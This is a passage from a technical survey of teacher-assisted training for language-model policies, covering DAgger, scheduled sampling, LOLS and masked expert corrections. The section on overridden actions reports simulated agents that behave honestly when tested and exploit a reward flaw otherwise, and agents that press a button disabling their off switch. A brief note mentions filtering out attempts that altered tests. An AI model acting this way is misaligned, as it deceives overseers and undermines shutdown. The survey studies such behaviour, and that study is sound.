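The last result is a worst-case separation between PrefixRL and standard reinforcement learning. The task is to guess a hidden string of $H$ binary digits, with a reward only if every digit is right. An unaided attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, so the chance of any success in $TN$ attempts is at most $TN\cdot2^{-H}$. For 100 digits and a billion attempts, that is less than one in $10^{21}$. PrefixRL can start from the first 99 digits, learn the last one, and work backwards, so the number of samples it needs doesn't grow exponentially with $H$. In the paper's formal statement, PrefixRL's advantage in success rate is at least $1-TN\cdot e^{-H}$, but the proof supports a slightly weaker bound, $1-TN\cdot2^{-H}$.

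The comparison is with a learner that has never seen a correct trace. A policy trained by plain imitation would also solve the task, since the single trace contains the whole string. The digits are also easy to find one at a time, because the starting policy guesses each correctly half the time. With masked openings of every length, the policy could therefore learn the digits from last to first. An opening that the policy writes only once in a thousand attempts is harder to learn, because masked training with separate parameters would still depend on the policy writing it.

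## Older theory of learners whose actions are partly chosen by others

In the 2010s, before today's language models, researchers studied captioning models, sentence parsers and game-playing agents to understand the gap between practising with a teacher's actions and acting alone. Many of their results hold for any policy that chooses actions in sequence, including a language model, whose actions are tokens. Each result depends on an assumption about the teacher, the task or the update, and some of these assumptions fit language models better than others.

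### Scheduled sampling

Next-token prediction trains a model only on prefixes from real text, but in use the model has to continue text it generated. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, mixes real and generated tokens in the training prefixes. At each position, the loss measures how well the model predicts the real token from the prefix so far. The next token added to the prefix is the real one with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise one sampled from the model. During training, $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.

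Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that this objective is inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true distribution, a different distribution gets the best score. For texts of two tokens, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z}\|Q_{2|z})+(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|Q_{2|z})$$

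where $P$ is the distribution of real text and $Q$ is the model's. The subscript $2|z$ means the second token given that the first is $z$, while $P_2$ is the distribution of second tokens over all texts. The trouble comes from the last term. The model sees a first token $z$ that it sampled itself, but its target comes from a real text whose first token is hidden from it. The best prediction is then the overall frequency of each second token, whatever $z$ happens to be.

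Suppose the data are AA and BB, half each. When the model sees the prefix A, there is a probability $\epsilon$ that the A is real, in which case the next token is A. Otherwise the model sampled the A, and the text behind it is equally likely to be AA or BB. The best probability for a second A is therefore

$$\epsilon+\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}=\frac{1+\epsilon}{2}$$

With $\epsilon=1$ the model writes only AA and BB. With $\epsilon=0.5$ a quarter of its texts are AB or BA, which never occur in the data, and with $\epsilon=0$ half are.

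Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which symbols are common at each position and ignoring the text before them. Such a model recovers from its mistakes only because its predictions don't depend on them. Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest, and Huszár speculates that it worked there because training stopped before it converged. The bias also shrinks when the prompt leaves little choice about the answer, and a picture rules out most captions.

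The proof concerns how the training samples are built, so it applies to language models of any size. The same bias arises whenever someone replaces an early token and keeps the later text written for the original. In the running example, replacing the teacher's A with the policy's B while keeping the teacher's continuation would train the policy to continue after B as if it had written A.

### DAgger

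Scheduled sampling does not determine what should follow the model's own token. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, get this information from the teacher. Their method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), first trains a policy on the teacher's own runs. The policy then acts, and in every situation it reaches, the teacher gives the action it would have taken there. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far and repeats. In the early rounds, the teacher can also take some of the actions.

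The theory compares this with plain imitation. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the teacher $\pi^*$ with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the teacher reaches, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because an error can occur at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. Ross and colleagues note that some problems really do show this quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

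$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

The formula fits a task with two symbols in which each symbol must repeat the one before. After a slip, the policy keeps repeating the wrong symbol until another slip corrects it. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a policy that always sees the correct previous symbol makes one mistake per 100 symbols on average. When it relies on its own output, it makes about 29 mistakes over 100 symbols and about 0.5 over 10, so a text ten times as long contains about 55 times as many mistakes.

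DAgger's bound uses the rate of disagreement in the situations that the policy itself reaches. If that rate is $\epsilon$, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one departure from the teacher's choice can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof works by splicing. Let the policy act for the first $t$ steps and the teacher for the rest, and raise $t$ from 0 to $T$ one step at a time. Each increase hands one more action to the policy. That action differs from the teacher's with average probability $\epsilon$, and a difference costs at most $u$, so the $T$ increases together cost at most $uT\epsilon$.

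If the teacher can undo a mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. If nobody can undo it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation. In the running example, opening with B is a mistake that nobody can undo. Both DAgger and plain imitation would still teach the policy to open with A, since that is the teacher's answer to the bare prompt.

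Many language tasks give a single reward at the end, so the total cost is at most 1 and the gap between the two bounds narrows. If the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation, an imitator leaves the teacher's path with probability at most $T\epsilon$, so it loses at most $T\epsilon$ and its bound no longer grows with the square of $T$. DAgger's bound is still $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is now the largest drop in the teacher's chance of success that one wrong token can cause. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on how often a teacher can still succeed after the policy has started badly.

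Ross and colleagues' full theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and the number of training rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. A neural network's loss isn't bowl-shaped in its parameters, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover DAgger for language-model agents, although the reasoning behind it still applies.

The DAgger experiments used simple linear models. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by a human driver didn't improve a policy trained only on that driver's laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. A policy trained with 15 rounds of DAgger never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the teacher's play often stayed stuck when it ended up right against one. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition,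 where the policy used its guess for one letter to help predict the next. Accuracy was 85.5 percent with DAgger and 83.6 percent when the policy was trained with the correct previous letter. The previous letter was only a small part of that policy's input, while a language model's own earlier tokens can make up most of its input.

### Who writes the opening and who writes the rest

*Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019) gives a general recipe for the family of methods that includes DAgger. A roll-in policy acts up to some point. The method then considers every possible next action, and a roll-out policy completes the attempt from each one to show where it leads. Training moves the learner towards the actions with the best outcomes. Either policy can be the teacher, the learner or a mixture, and either can use information that won't be available after training, such as the correct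 answer.

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, worked out which combinations are sound. In their own method, LOLS, the policy writes the opening. For each possible next action, either the teacher or the policy, chosen at random, completes the attempt. The table gives their verdict on each combination and the accuracy of a sentence parser trained that way with a bad teacher that made arbitrary legal moves. Accuracy is the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right parent word.

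| | Teacher writes the rest | Teacher or policy, at random | Policy writes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher writes the opening** | Inconsistent (68.7) | Inconsistent (65.4) | Inconsistent (66.7) |
| **Policy writes the opening** | Not locally optimal (75.8) | Good (89.4) | Reinforcement learning (87.5) |

"Inconsistent" means that a policy can learn its training examples perfectly and still do much worse than the teacher. In Chang and colleagues' counterexample, the teacher picks action $a$, but action $b$ leads to an equally good result if the teacher takes over afterwards, so training does not penalize $b$. When the policy picks $b$ and has to continue by itself, it reaches a situation in which it was never trained to act, and it does badly. Letting the policy write the opening fixes this, because training then includes the situations that follow $b$.

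A policy is locally optimal if changing any single decision wouldn't improve its result. If the teacher is poor, having it write every ending can produce a policy that isn't locally optimal, because the endings show how well the teacher would do after each action, not how well the policy would do. The method in the bottom-right cell doesn't use the teacher at all. Chang and colleagues consider this a bad choice in general because it turns the task into a much harder reinforcement learning problem, though it worked well for this parser.

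With an optimal teacher, the best parser was trained with the policy writing the openings and the teacher writing the endings. It scored 90.7 percent, just above LOLS at 90.5. When the policy wrote the endings, openings by the teacher gave 88.2 percent and openings by the policy gave 86.9, which is an exception to Chang and colleagues' conclusion that openings by the teacher are always bad. On part-of-speech tagging, who wrote the opening made almost no difference.

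LOLS comes with a guarantee about a weighted sum of two quantities: how far the policy falls short of the teacher, and how far it falls short of its own best one-step changes. With $\beta$ for the probability that the teacher writes the ending,

$$\beta\big(J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{ref}})\big)+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\bar\pi)-\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_{\bar\pi}}\big[Q^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi)\big]\Big)\le T\delta_N$$

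Here $\bar\pi$ is the average of the policies from all training rounds and $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the teacher. The expectation is the cost of following $\bar\pi$ to step $t$, letting another policy $\pi$ choose one action and then returning to $\bar\pi$. If the right-hand side is small, the policy is either nearly as good as the teacher and nearly locally optimal, or substantially better than the teacher. But $\delta_N$ does not necessarily go to zero with more data. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) explains that a gap remains when the next step that is best under the teacher's endings differs from the one that is best under the policy's own. Its preferred method trains first on the teacher's judgement, then switches to a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher writes some of the openings and the policy writes the endings. This avoids averaging the two judgements.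 Chang and colleagues also construct tasks in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates exponential in $T$ to reach a local optimum.

LOLS would solve the running example quickly because it tries every possible opening, including A. That was practical for a parser with three possible actions, but a language model has many thousands of possible tokens at every position. Its training can sample only a few of them, and A would hardly ever be one.

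Reinforcement learning from masked teacher openings belongs in the top-right cell of the table, but the counterexample only partly applies to it. In Chang and colleagues' scheme, each training example concerns a single decision, so when the teacher writes the openings, no example comes after a mistake. Reinforcement learning updates every token the policy writes after the opening, including those that follow its own mistakes. The policy still gets no practice with the openings it would write itself, but Setlur and colleagues' unassisted problems provide that practice.

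### Plans that the imitator can't finish

When the teacher writes the ending, the reward for an opening depends on how well the teacher can finish it. Suppose a problem has an elegant solution and a plain one. The teacher completes the elegant one 95 percent of the time and the plain one 90 percent, while the policy completes the elegant one 10 percent of the time and the plain one 40 percent. The teacher's endings make the elegant opening look better, although the policy would succeed four times as often with the plain one. Simple imitation can also teach the policy to choose the elegant opening, because the loss on the opening doesn't depend on whether the policy can write what comes next. A policy can therefore learn to begin a proof as an expert would but be unable to finish it.

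Paul Christiano describes a closely related failure in the blog post *Against mimicry*. A human stacks blocks in three seconds in 95 percent of attempts and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the human does. If the robot fails with probability $f$, it matches the human with probability $0.05f$, which is highest when the robot always fails. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{human})$ is lowest in the same case, because it is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, which the human never does. A less perverse measure is how accurately a judge who sees one attempt can guess who made it. The judge does equally well whether the robot fails 5 percent of the time or always, so this measure still gives the robot no reason to prefer the slow success that its owner wants.

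Another of Christiano's posts, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives an example closer to the unfinished proof. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, which is something the agent can't learn to do. A classifier trained to tell the two players apart may then treat collecting a star as the sign of a human. An agent rewarded for fooling the classifier chases stars it can't get and ends up with few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

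Christiano considers two remedies. The first is to reward results, which would lead the policy in the proof example to the plain solution. The second, from *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the human do the task in a way the machine can copy. The human tries to succeed while acting like the machine, which in turn tries to imitate the human. This method can teach only what both can do in the same way, so a machine that can only crawl would not learn to move at all from a human who can only walk.

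All of this assumes that the learner never becomes able to match the teacher. A language model gives every text some probability, so it can in principle write any text, but a small model that imitates the long reasoning of a much larger one may be almost unable to reproduce it. If further training teaches the model to finish what it starts, then it was right to learn the elegant opening.

### Taking one's own text for evidence

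A teacher may know something that isn't in the prompt, so an opening the teacher writes can carry information that the same opening wouldn't carry if the policy wrote it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a sequence model trained on a teacher's behaviour treats its own actions as if the teacher had chosen them.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A teacher who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this, without seeing what the teacher knew, correctly learns that the teacher opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the model chooses by itself, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

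Their second example shows how the error builds up. There are five slot machines, one of which is best. It pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The teacher knows which is best and plays it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model doesn't know. Suppose it plays machine 3. If it treats its own choice as if the teacher had made it, its belief that the best machine is $\theta$ becomes

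$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

where $a$ is the choice and $o$ is the outcome. The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ doesn't belong there, because the model's choice had nothing to do with $\theta$. The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which means that something outside the teacher's usual process set the action. The factor then drops out:

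$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The table shows how each play of machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any particular other machine, is the best.

| Outcome | Own choice taken as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| It doesn't pay | × 2 | × 1/3 |

If the model treats its own choice as evidence, its confidence in machine 3 doubles even when the machine fails to pay. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In one of their three such simulated runs, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and collected five payments. A second run settled mostly on another wrong machine, and the third found the right one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs moved towards the best machine.

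To train a model that behaves this way, Ortega and colleagues let it sample its own action and add that action to the history. A teacher that knows the hidden fact then gives the action it would have taken, and the loss applies to the teacher's action. They call this counterfactual teaching. The procedure resembles DAgger but serves a different purpose. DAgger is less useful if the policy can predict the teacher's choices exactly, whereas the bias from a hidden fact remains however large the model is and however much data it sees.

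Counterfactual teaching also makes scheduled sampling look more reasonable. Suppose the texts AA and BB come from a teacher who was told a secret letter and wrote it twice. A model that doesn't know the letter learns nothing about it by guessing A, so its chance of writing A again should be one half, which is the answer scheduled sampling gives with $\epsilon=0$. That answer is right for a model meant to act sensibly without knowing the secret, but wrong for one meant to produce text that looks like the data. The original text is a valid target here only because the teacher would write the same second letter whatever came first. In most writing the next words depend on the earlier ones, and a fixed collection of texts doesn't contain what the author would have written after a different start. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such a collection as an open problem.

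The older theory's assumption that the teacher knew something the policy can't see carries over to language models. A worked solution may open with the right lemma because its author had already tried ten others and left them out. A policy that imitates such solutions learns that an opening lemma is usually the right one, and may apply this to a lemma it has just guessed. The effect is small if the prompt contains nearly everything the teacher knew.

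The remedy is harder to transfer, because the model would need to know who wrote each token. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a token and its intervened version as two symbols, and note that an interactive model would have to learn every token in both forms. Chat markers separate the user's words from the model's, but no marker shows when a teacher wrote the opening of an answer. Outcome rewards on the model's own text should reduce the bias, because they reflect what happens after the model's guesses rather than the teacher's informed choices.

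### Overriding the policy's action

A supervisor can also replace an action just after the policy chooses it, as a safety driver does by taking the wheel. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes this with a modified-action Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, rewards and rules for moving between states of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it covers a supervisor who tests the policy in one situation before trusting it in another.

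Their main experiment uses such a supervisor. The policy chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses the choice 10 percent of the time. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in each. If the policy reaches reality, the supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its action in reality with an abort, which earns −3. The table shows what each of four algorithms learned in all 100 of its runs, and the average reward that follows from these rules.

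| Algorithm | What it learned | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Choose reality, exploit in both places | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation, exploit in both places | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality, exploit there, behave honestly in the simulation | 2.7 |

Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. When the supervisor swaps an exploit for an abort, the −3 counts against aborting, and the estimate for exploiting stays high. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided every action is taken in every state infinitely often during training. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy. It estimates the next state's value using an action sampled from the policy, whether or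 not the supervisor would allow that action.

Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually carried out, so it learns that reality leads to aborts and stays away. It still ignores the possibility that the supervisor will override the action it is currently choosing. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward and account for every effect of the supervisor. In this experiment they produced a policy that behaves well during testing and exploits the flaw in the reward outside testing. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward is flawed.

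Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In a second environment, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes most later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignored the later loss of control, while the other two algorithms avoided it. In a third environment, a button disables the off switch, and the algorithms that avoided the whisky pressed the button.

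Langlois and Everitt build on Orseau and Armstrong's work on safely interruptible agents, in which an interruption temporarily replaces the policy with a fixed alternative. Orseau and Armstrong showed that such interruptions don't bias what Q-learning and a modified Sarsa learn, but do bias what ordinary Sarsa learns. The difference depends on which action the update treats as the next one. Another group had suggested that it depends on whether learning is off-policy or on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

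Language models are seldom trained with any of these four algorithms. Their advantage-weighted updates derive from another algorithm, REINFORCE. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four on one small problem, where the supervisor favoured actions to which the policy gave low probability. They left a full analysis to later work.

If the teacher's tokens in spliced text are masked and the switch between authors depends only on the text so far, the usual update is exact for success with the teacher's help. The policy therefore learns to use the teacher. For example, if the teacher rescues every attempt that starts carelessly, careless starts earn full reward and training does not discourage them.

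The effect is different when a supervisor reads each token that the policy proposes, replaces the bad ones and masks the replacements. The update then doesn't push the policy away from a rejected token, because that token is no longer in the text. Earlier tokens still receive credit for whatever happened after the replacement. As with empirical Sarsa, the policy responds to later overrides but not to the one at the current position. When a teacher writes only the opening, none of the policy's tokens come before it, so the policy can't learn to bring about the teacher's help.

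## Experiments in which a teacher takes over from the model partway

When the policy writes the first part of a sample and a teacher writes the rest, the sample contains both the policy's mistakes and the teacher's repairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the whole text raises the probability of both. Masking the loss on the policy's part trains it only on the repairs. In some experiments the mask makes no difference, and in one it accounts for nearly the whole benefit of training.

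### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues train on spliced samples of software repair, which they call on-policy expert corrections. The policy starts each attempt, and a teacher takes over at a random turn. At the switch, a program rewrites the earlier turns in the teacher's command format. The researchers discard samples that fail the software's tests, as well as any attempt that the policy finishes before the switch, because the mask would cover all of that attempt.

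The experiment used policies of two sizes. The larger policy had 32 billion parameters and had already learned from 2,000 complete solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as its teacher. The smaller had 7 billion parameters and had learned from 5,000 such solutions. Its teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from Claude.

The earlier imitation training hadn't kept such models close to the teacher, Claude. On ten tasks, Lauffer and colleagues used an embedding model to convert the history at each turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers, then measured the distance between the imitation-trained models' vectors and Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Different subsets of Claude's own attempts stayed close together throughout, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth. The random switch therefore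 lets the teacher take over from histories in the period when the two diverge fastest.

The table shows the share of tasks that the larger policy solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Today's leading models score far higher, so the figures in this section are useful only for comparing training methods.

| Further training of the 32B policy | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
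| 3,000 samples written entirely by the teacher | 36.0% |
| 961 spliced samples and 961 by the teacher | 39.0% |
| 961 spliced samples and 2,000 by the teacher | 40.0% |
| Spliced samples without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |
| Spliced samples without the mask | 31.8% |

A model trained on the even mixture of spliced and teacher-written samples, about 1,900 in all, solved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 samples by the teacher alone. It also did better than a model trained only on spliced samples. One likely reason is that the opening of a spliced sample is masked, so the policy has no target for its first turns. Samples that the teacher writes from the start provide those targets, while spliced samples cover situations that the teacher would rarely get into.

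### What the mask changed

Without the mask, the larger policy finished at 31.8 percent, almost where it had started. The smaller policy, which Lauffer and colleagues scored on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, rose from 13.3 to 17 percent with or without the mask. Training on attempts that the policy wrote from beginning to end had little effect on the smaller policy and made the larger one much worse, even though the researchers kept only successful attempts.

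The difference for the larger policy is 41 tasks out of 500, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test tasks, although a second training run might give a different figure. The equal scores for the smaller policy are less informative. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a real effect of several points can't be ruled out. Training also improved the smaller policy by only 3.7 points, so there was less gain for the mask to preserve.

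A short calculation suggests why unmasked turns might cancel the benefit. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the openings and $\pi$ the policy during training. Before any filtering, imitating those openings means minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\log\pi(y)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)+\text{constant}$$

which is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$. At the start of training, the policy's own tokens therefore exert no average push. Once the teacher's tokens have moved the policy, they pull it back towards its old behaviour. The filter for success tilts this pull towards openings that the teacher can rescue, which may still be poor ones. Lauffer and colleagues also went through the data three times, which can make a policy more certain of whatever it happened to write.

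The policy's failures are consistent with such a pull. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed attempt and name a cause. GPT-5 blamed a failure to follow instructions for 40.8 percent of the wrong patches the larger policy submitted before the new training, 24.2 percent after the best masked training and 47.0 percent after unmasked training. The unmasked policy thus failed in much the same way as the original, and about as often.

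### Filters and the timing of the switch

A sample can pass the tests and still not be worth imitating. Some policies get stuck in loops, usually reading the same files in small pieces, but still solve an easy task. Lauffer and colleagues remove a sample if it contains the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. For the larger policy, this rule removed only 45 samples, or 3.6 percent, but leaving them in lowered the score from 40 to 36.4 percent. For the smaller policy, it removed 8.5 percent of samples, and leaving them in lowered the score from 17 to 11 percent, below the score before training.

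A mask over the policy's turns can't fully prevent this problem, because the teacher reads those turns and may carry on in the same way. In the sample described earlier, the policy fails to find a bug in 29 turns and spends most of them reading and rereading files in blocks of 50 lines. After the switch, the teacher uses its first two actions to read the next two blocks of the same file before it identifies the fault. Those two actions continue the policy's habit, but the mask keeps them as targets because they are foreign tokens.

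A teacher's attempt doesn't always have to succeed to be useful for training, either. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a teacher's complete attempts at similar software tasks. Removing low-quality successes, such as attempts that had altered the tests, raised the score by 0.6 points. Adding about 4,000 attempts that found the right file but failed to repair it raised the score by another 1.2 points.

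The evidence on when to switch is weak. Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger policy on three sets of 372 spliced samples, each along with an equal number of samples written by the teacher. The policy scored 31.0 percent after training on switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4 percent for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6 percent for turns 16 to 30. The paper concludes that later switching helps more, but the largest difference is only eight tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. None of the three is clearly above the policy's score of 31.2 percent before this training. The sets also differ in their tasks, because a late switch is possible only if the policy hasn't already finished.

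*PivotOPD* (2026) has the teacher choose which turns to correct instead of picking one at random. The teacher reads a finished attempt and its outcome, picks several turns where the policy may have gone wrong and names a better action for each. The policy then trains on recovering from the situation just after the mistake. In 77.8 percent of failed attempts at simulated household tasks, at least one chosen turn was within one turn of the real mistake, at least twice the rate for random turns.

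### Unmasked errors in synthetic mathematics

In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a mask was unnecessary under very different conditions. They trained small models from scratch on school-style mathematics problems that a program generated. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, and each sentence of a solution computes one of them. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

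Before each correct sentence, the program had a fixed probability of inserting the beginning of such a mistake and a marker for going back. It could insert several in a row. Ye and colleagues trained on the same number of tokens at every error rate, so models trained with more errors saw fewer problems. They also tried adding the errors later, to a model already trained on perfect solutions, using either ordinary training of all its parameters or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives average accuracy over all their test sets.

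| Training data and method | Errors unmasked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no errors | 91.8% | – |
| From scratch, error rate 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| From scratch, error rate 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Smallest LoRA, error rate 0.2 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Largest LoRA, error rate 0.2 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Later training of all parameters, error rate 0.2 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

In training from scratch, the errors helped, and masking them changed the average by at most 0.2 points. On one set of especially hard problems, accuracy rose from 78 percent without errors to 94 percent at an error rate of 0.5.

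The models rarely repeated the unmasked errors at test time. With an error rate of 0.2, a training solution of 20 sentences contains about five inserted errors on average, but the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long ones. With an error rate of 0.5, such a solution contains about 20 errors, and the model went back two to four times. Masking the errors reduced the number. The model went back more often in solutions that turned out wrong.

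Much of the difference comes from how a program picks tokens from the trained model. In an example from Ye and colleagues, two possible next steps are correct and eight are wrong. If half of the training examples contain an error at that point, a model that has learned the error rate accurately gives each correct step a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06. A program that always takes the most likely step will choose a correct one. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would produce many more errors.

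Ye and colleagues also found that recognising an error is much easier than repairing it. They trained a small probe on the activations of a model that had seen only correct solutions. Just after the model had started on a quantity too early, the probe detected the problem about 60 percent of the time. When the model rewrote every sentence that the probe flagged, accuracy on the hard problems rose only from 78 to 80 percent. Training from scratch on errors and corrections raised it to about 95 percent.

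The LoRA results are closer to those for the 32-billion-parameter software agent. With the smallest LoRA, unmasked errors pulled accuracy well below the original 91.8 percent, and masking them recovered most of the lost accuracy. The mask made less difference as the number of trainable parameters grew. Ye and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors requires large changes to the model, and that developers should add errors and corrections during pretraining. But their own result from training all parameters shows that a model can also learn this after pretraining, if the developer does about as much training again.

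### Replacing the policy's action as the target

DAgger uses the teacher's action as the target, so it doesn't have to choose between masking the policy's action and imitating it. Its error bound depends on how well the teacher can recover from the policy's mistakes. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of a similar idea. The learner, GPT-2-XL, wrote the opening of a short explanation and GPT-4 finished it, and the learner's part grew longer after each pass through the data. People then compared the learner's explanations with GPT-4's on 100 examples. On unlikely endings to short stories, the learner won 17 percent of comparisons and lost 67 percent after this training, compared with 6 and 72 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A learner trained to imitate a fixed set of GPT-4's explanations and make its own less likely lost slightly fewer comparisons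 on the stories, so having the teacher take over partway was not the only way to improve.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* applies the idea to software repair, with policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. In the turn-by-turn version, each turn is randomly assigned to the policy or the teacher, and the teacher's share falls towards zero over training. In the takeover version, the policy acts up to a chosen turn and the teacher finishes, and the policy's part grows over training. Both versions call the teacher at every turn to supply a target, including at the early turns that Lauffer and colleagues mask.

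The training data contained 2,338 tasks, and the table gives scores on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes every token and learns from the teacher's token probabilities.

| Training method | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
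| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, takeover version | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn-by-turn version | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO used a smaller set of 293 tasks, so its row isn't directly comparable to the others. The turn-by-turn version beat the takeover version at both sizes, but by only about a dozen tasks each time.

The teacher's turns helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, both versions of DAgger solved 20 percent of a 100-task subset, against 13 percent for on-policy distillation, in which a weak policy had to attempt each task alone. Imitation of the teacher's complete attempts also reached 20 percent but then levelled off, while the turn-by-turn version of DAgger rose to 26 percent.

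A measurement of drift fits this account. The researchers ran each trained 4-billion-parameter policy on 100 tasks and compared its token probabilities with the teacher's in the situations it reached. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126. Under both versions of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This supports training on situations the policy creates. None of the runs used the policy's own actions as targets, so we can't tell how much harm those would have done.

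### Other tests of masking wrong steps

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison to the study by Lauffer and colleagues. In it, a teacher watches an agent work through simulated shopping, household and science tasks. When the agent takes a wrong action, the teacher writes the next turn in the agent's voice, explaining and correcting the mistake, and then the agent resumes. Chen, Xu and colleagues kept 708 successful samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them and half of an existing set of expert attempts.

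The corrections helped whether or not the wrong steps were masked. The average reward was 0.672 with masking and 0.665 without it, compared with 0.624 for training on the half set alone and 0.636 for training on the full set of expert attempts. Masking had larger effects on some tasks, raising the reward from 0.576 to 0.660 on unfamiliar science tasks and lowering it from 0.816 to 0.716 on familiar household tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do less harm in the household tasks, so a model that has learned some of those actions can explore more.

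Tao and colleagues masked a teacher's mistakes instead of the policy's, dropping the loss on steps that led to an error message or a failing test. Masking these steps and putting easier tasks first together raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 3.8 points, but that figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. Error messages and failing tests also don't always indicate mistakes, since programmers often run a failing test on purpose to reproduce a bug. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an agent for satellite data likewise learns with its faulty turns masked and the error messages and recoveries left in.

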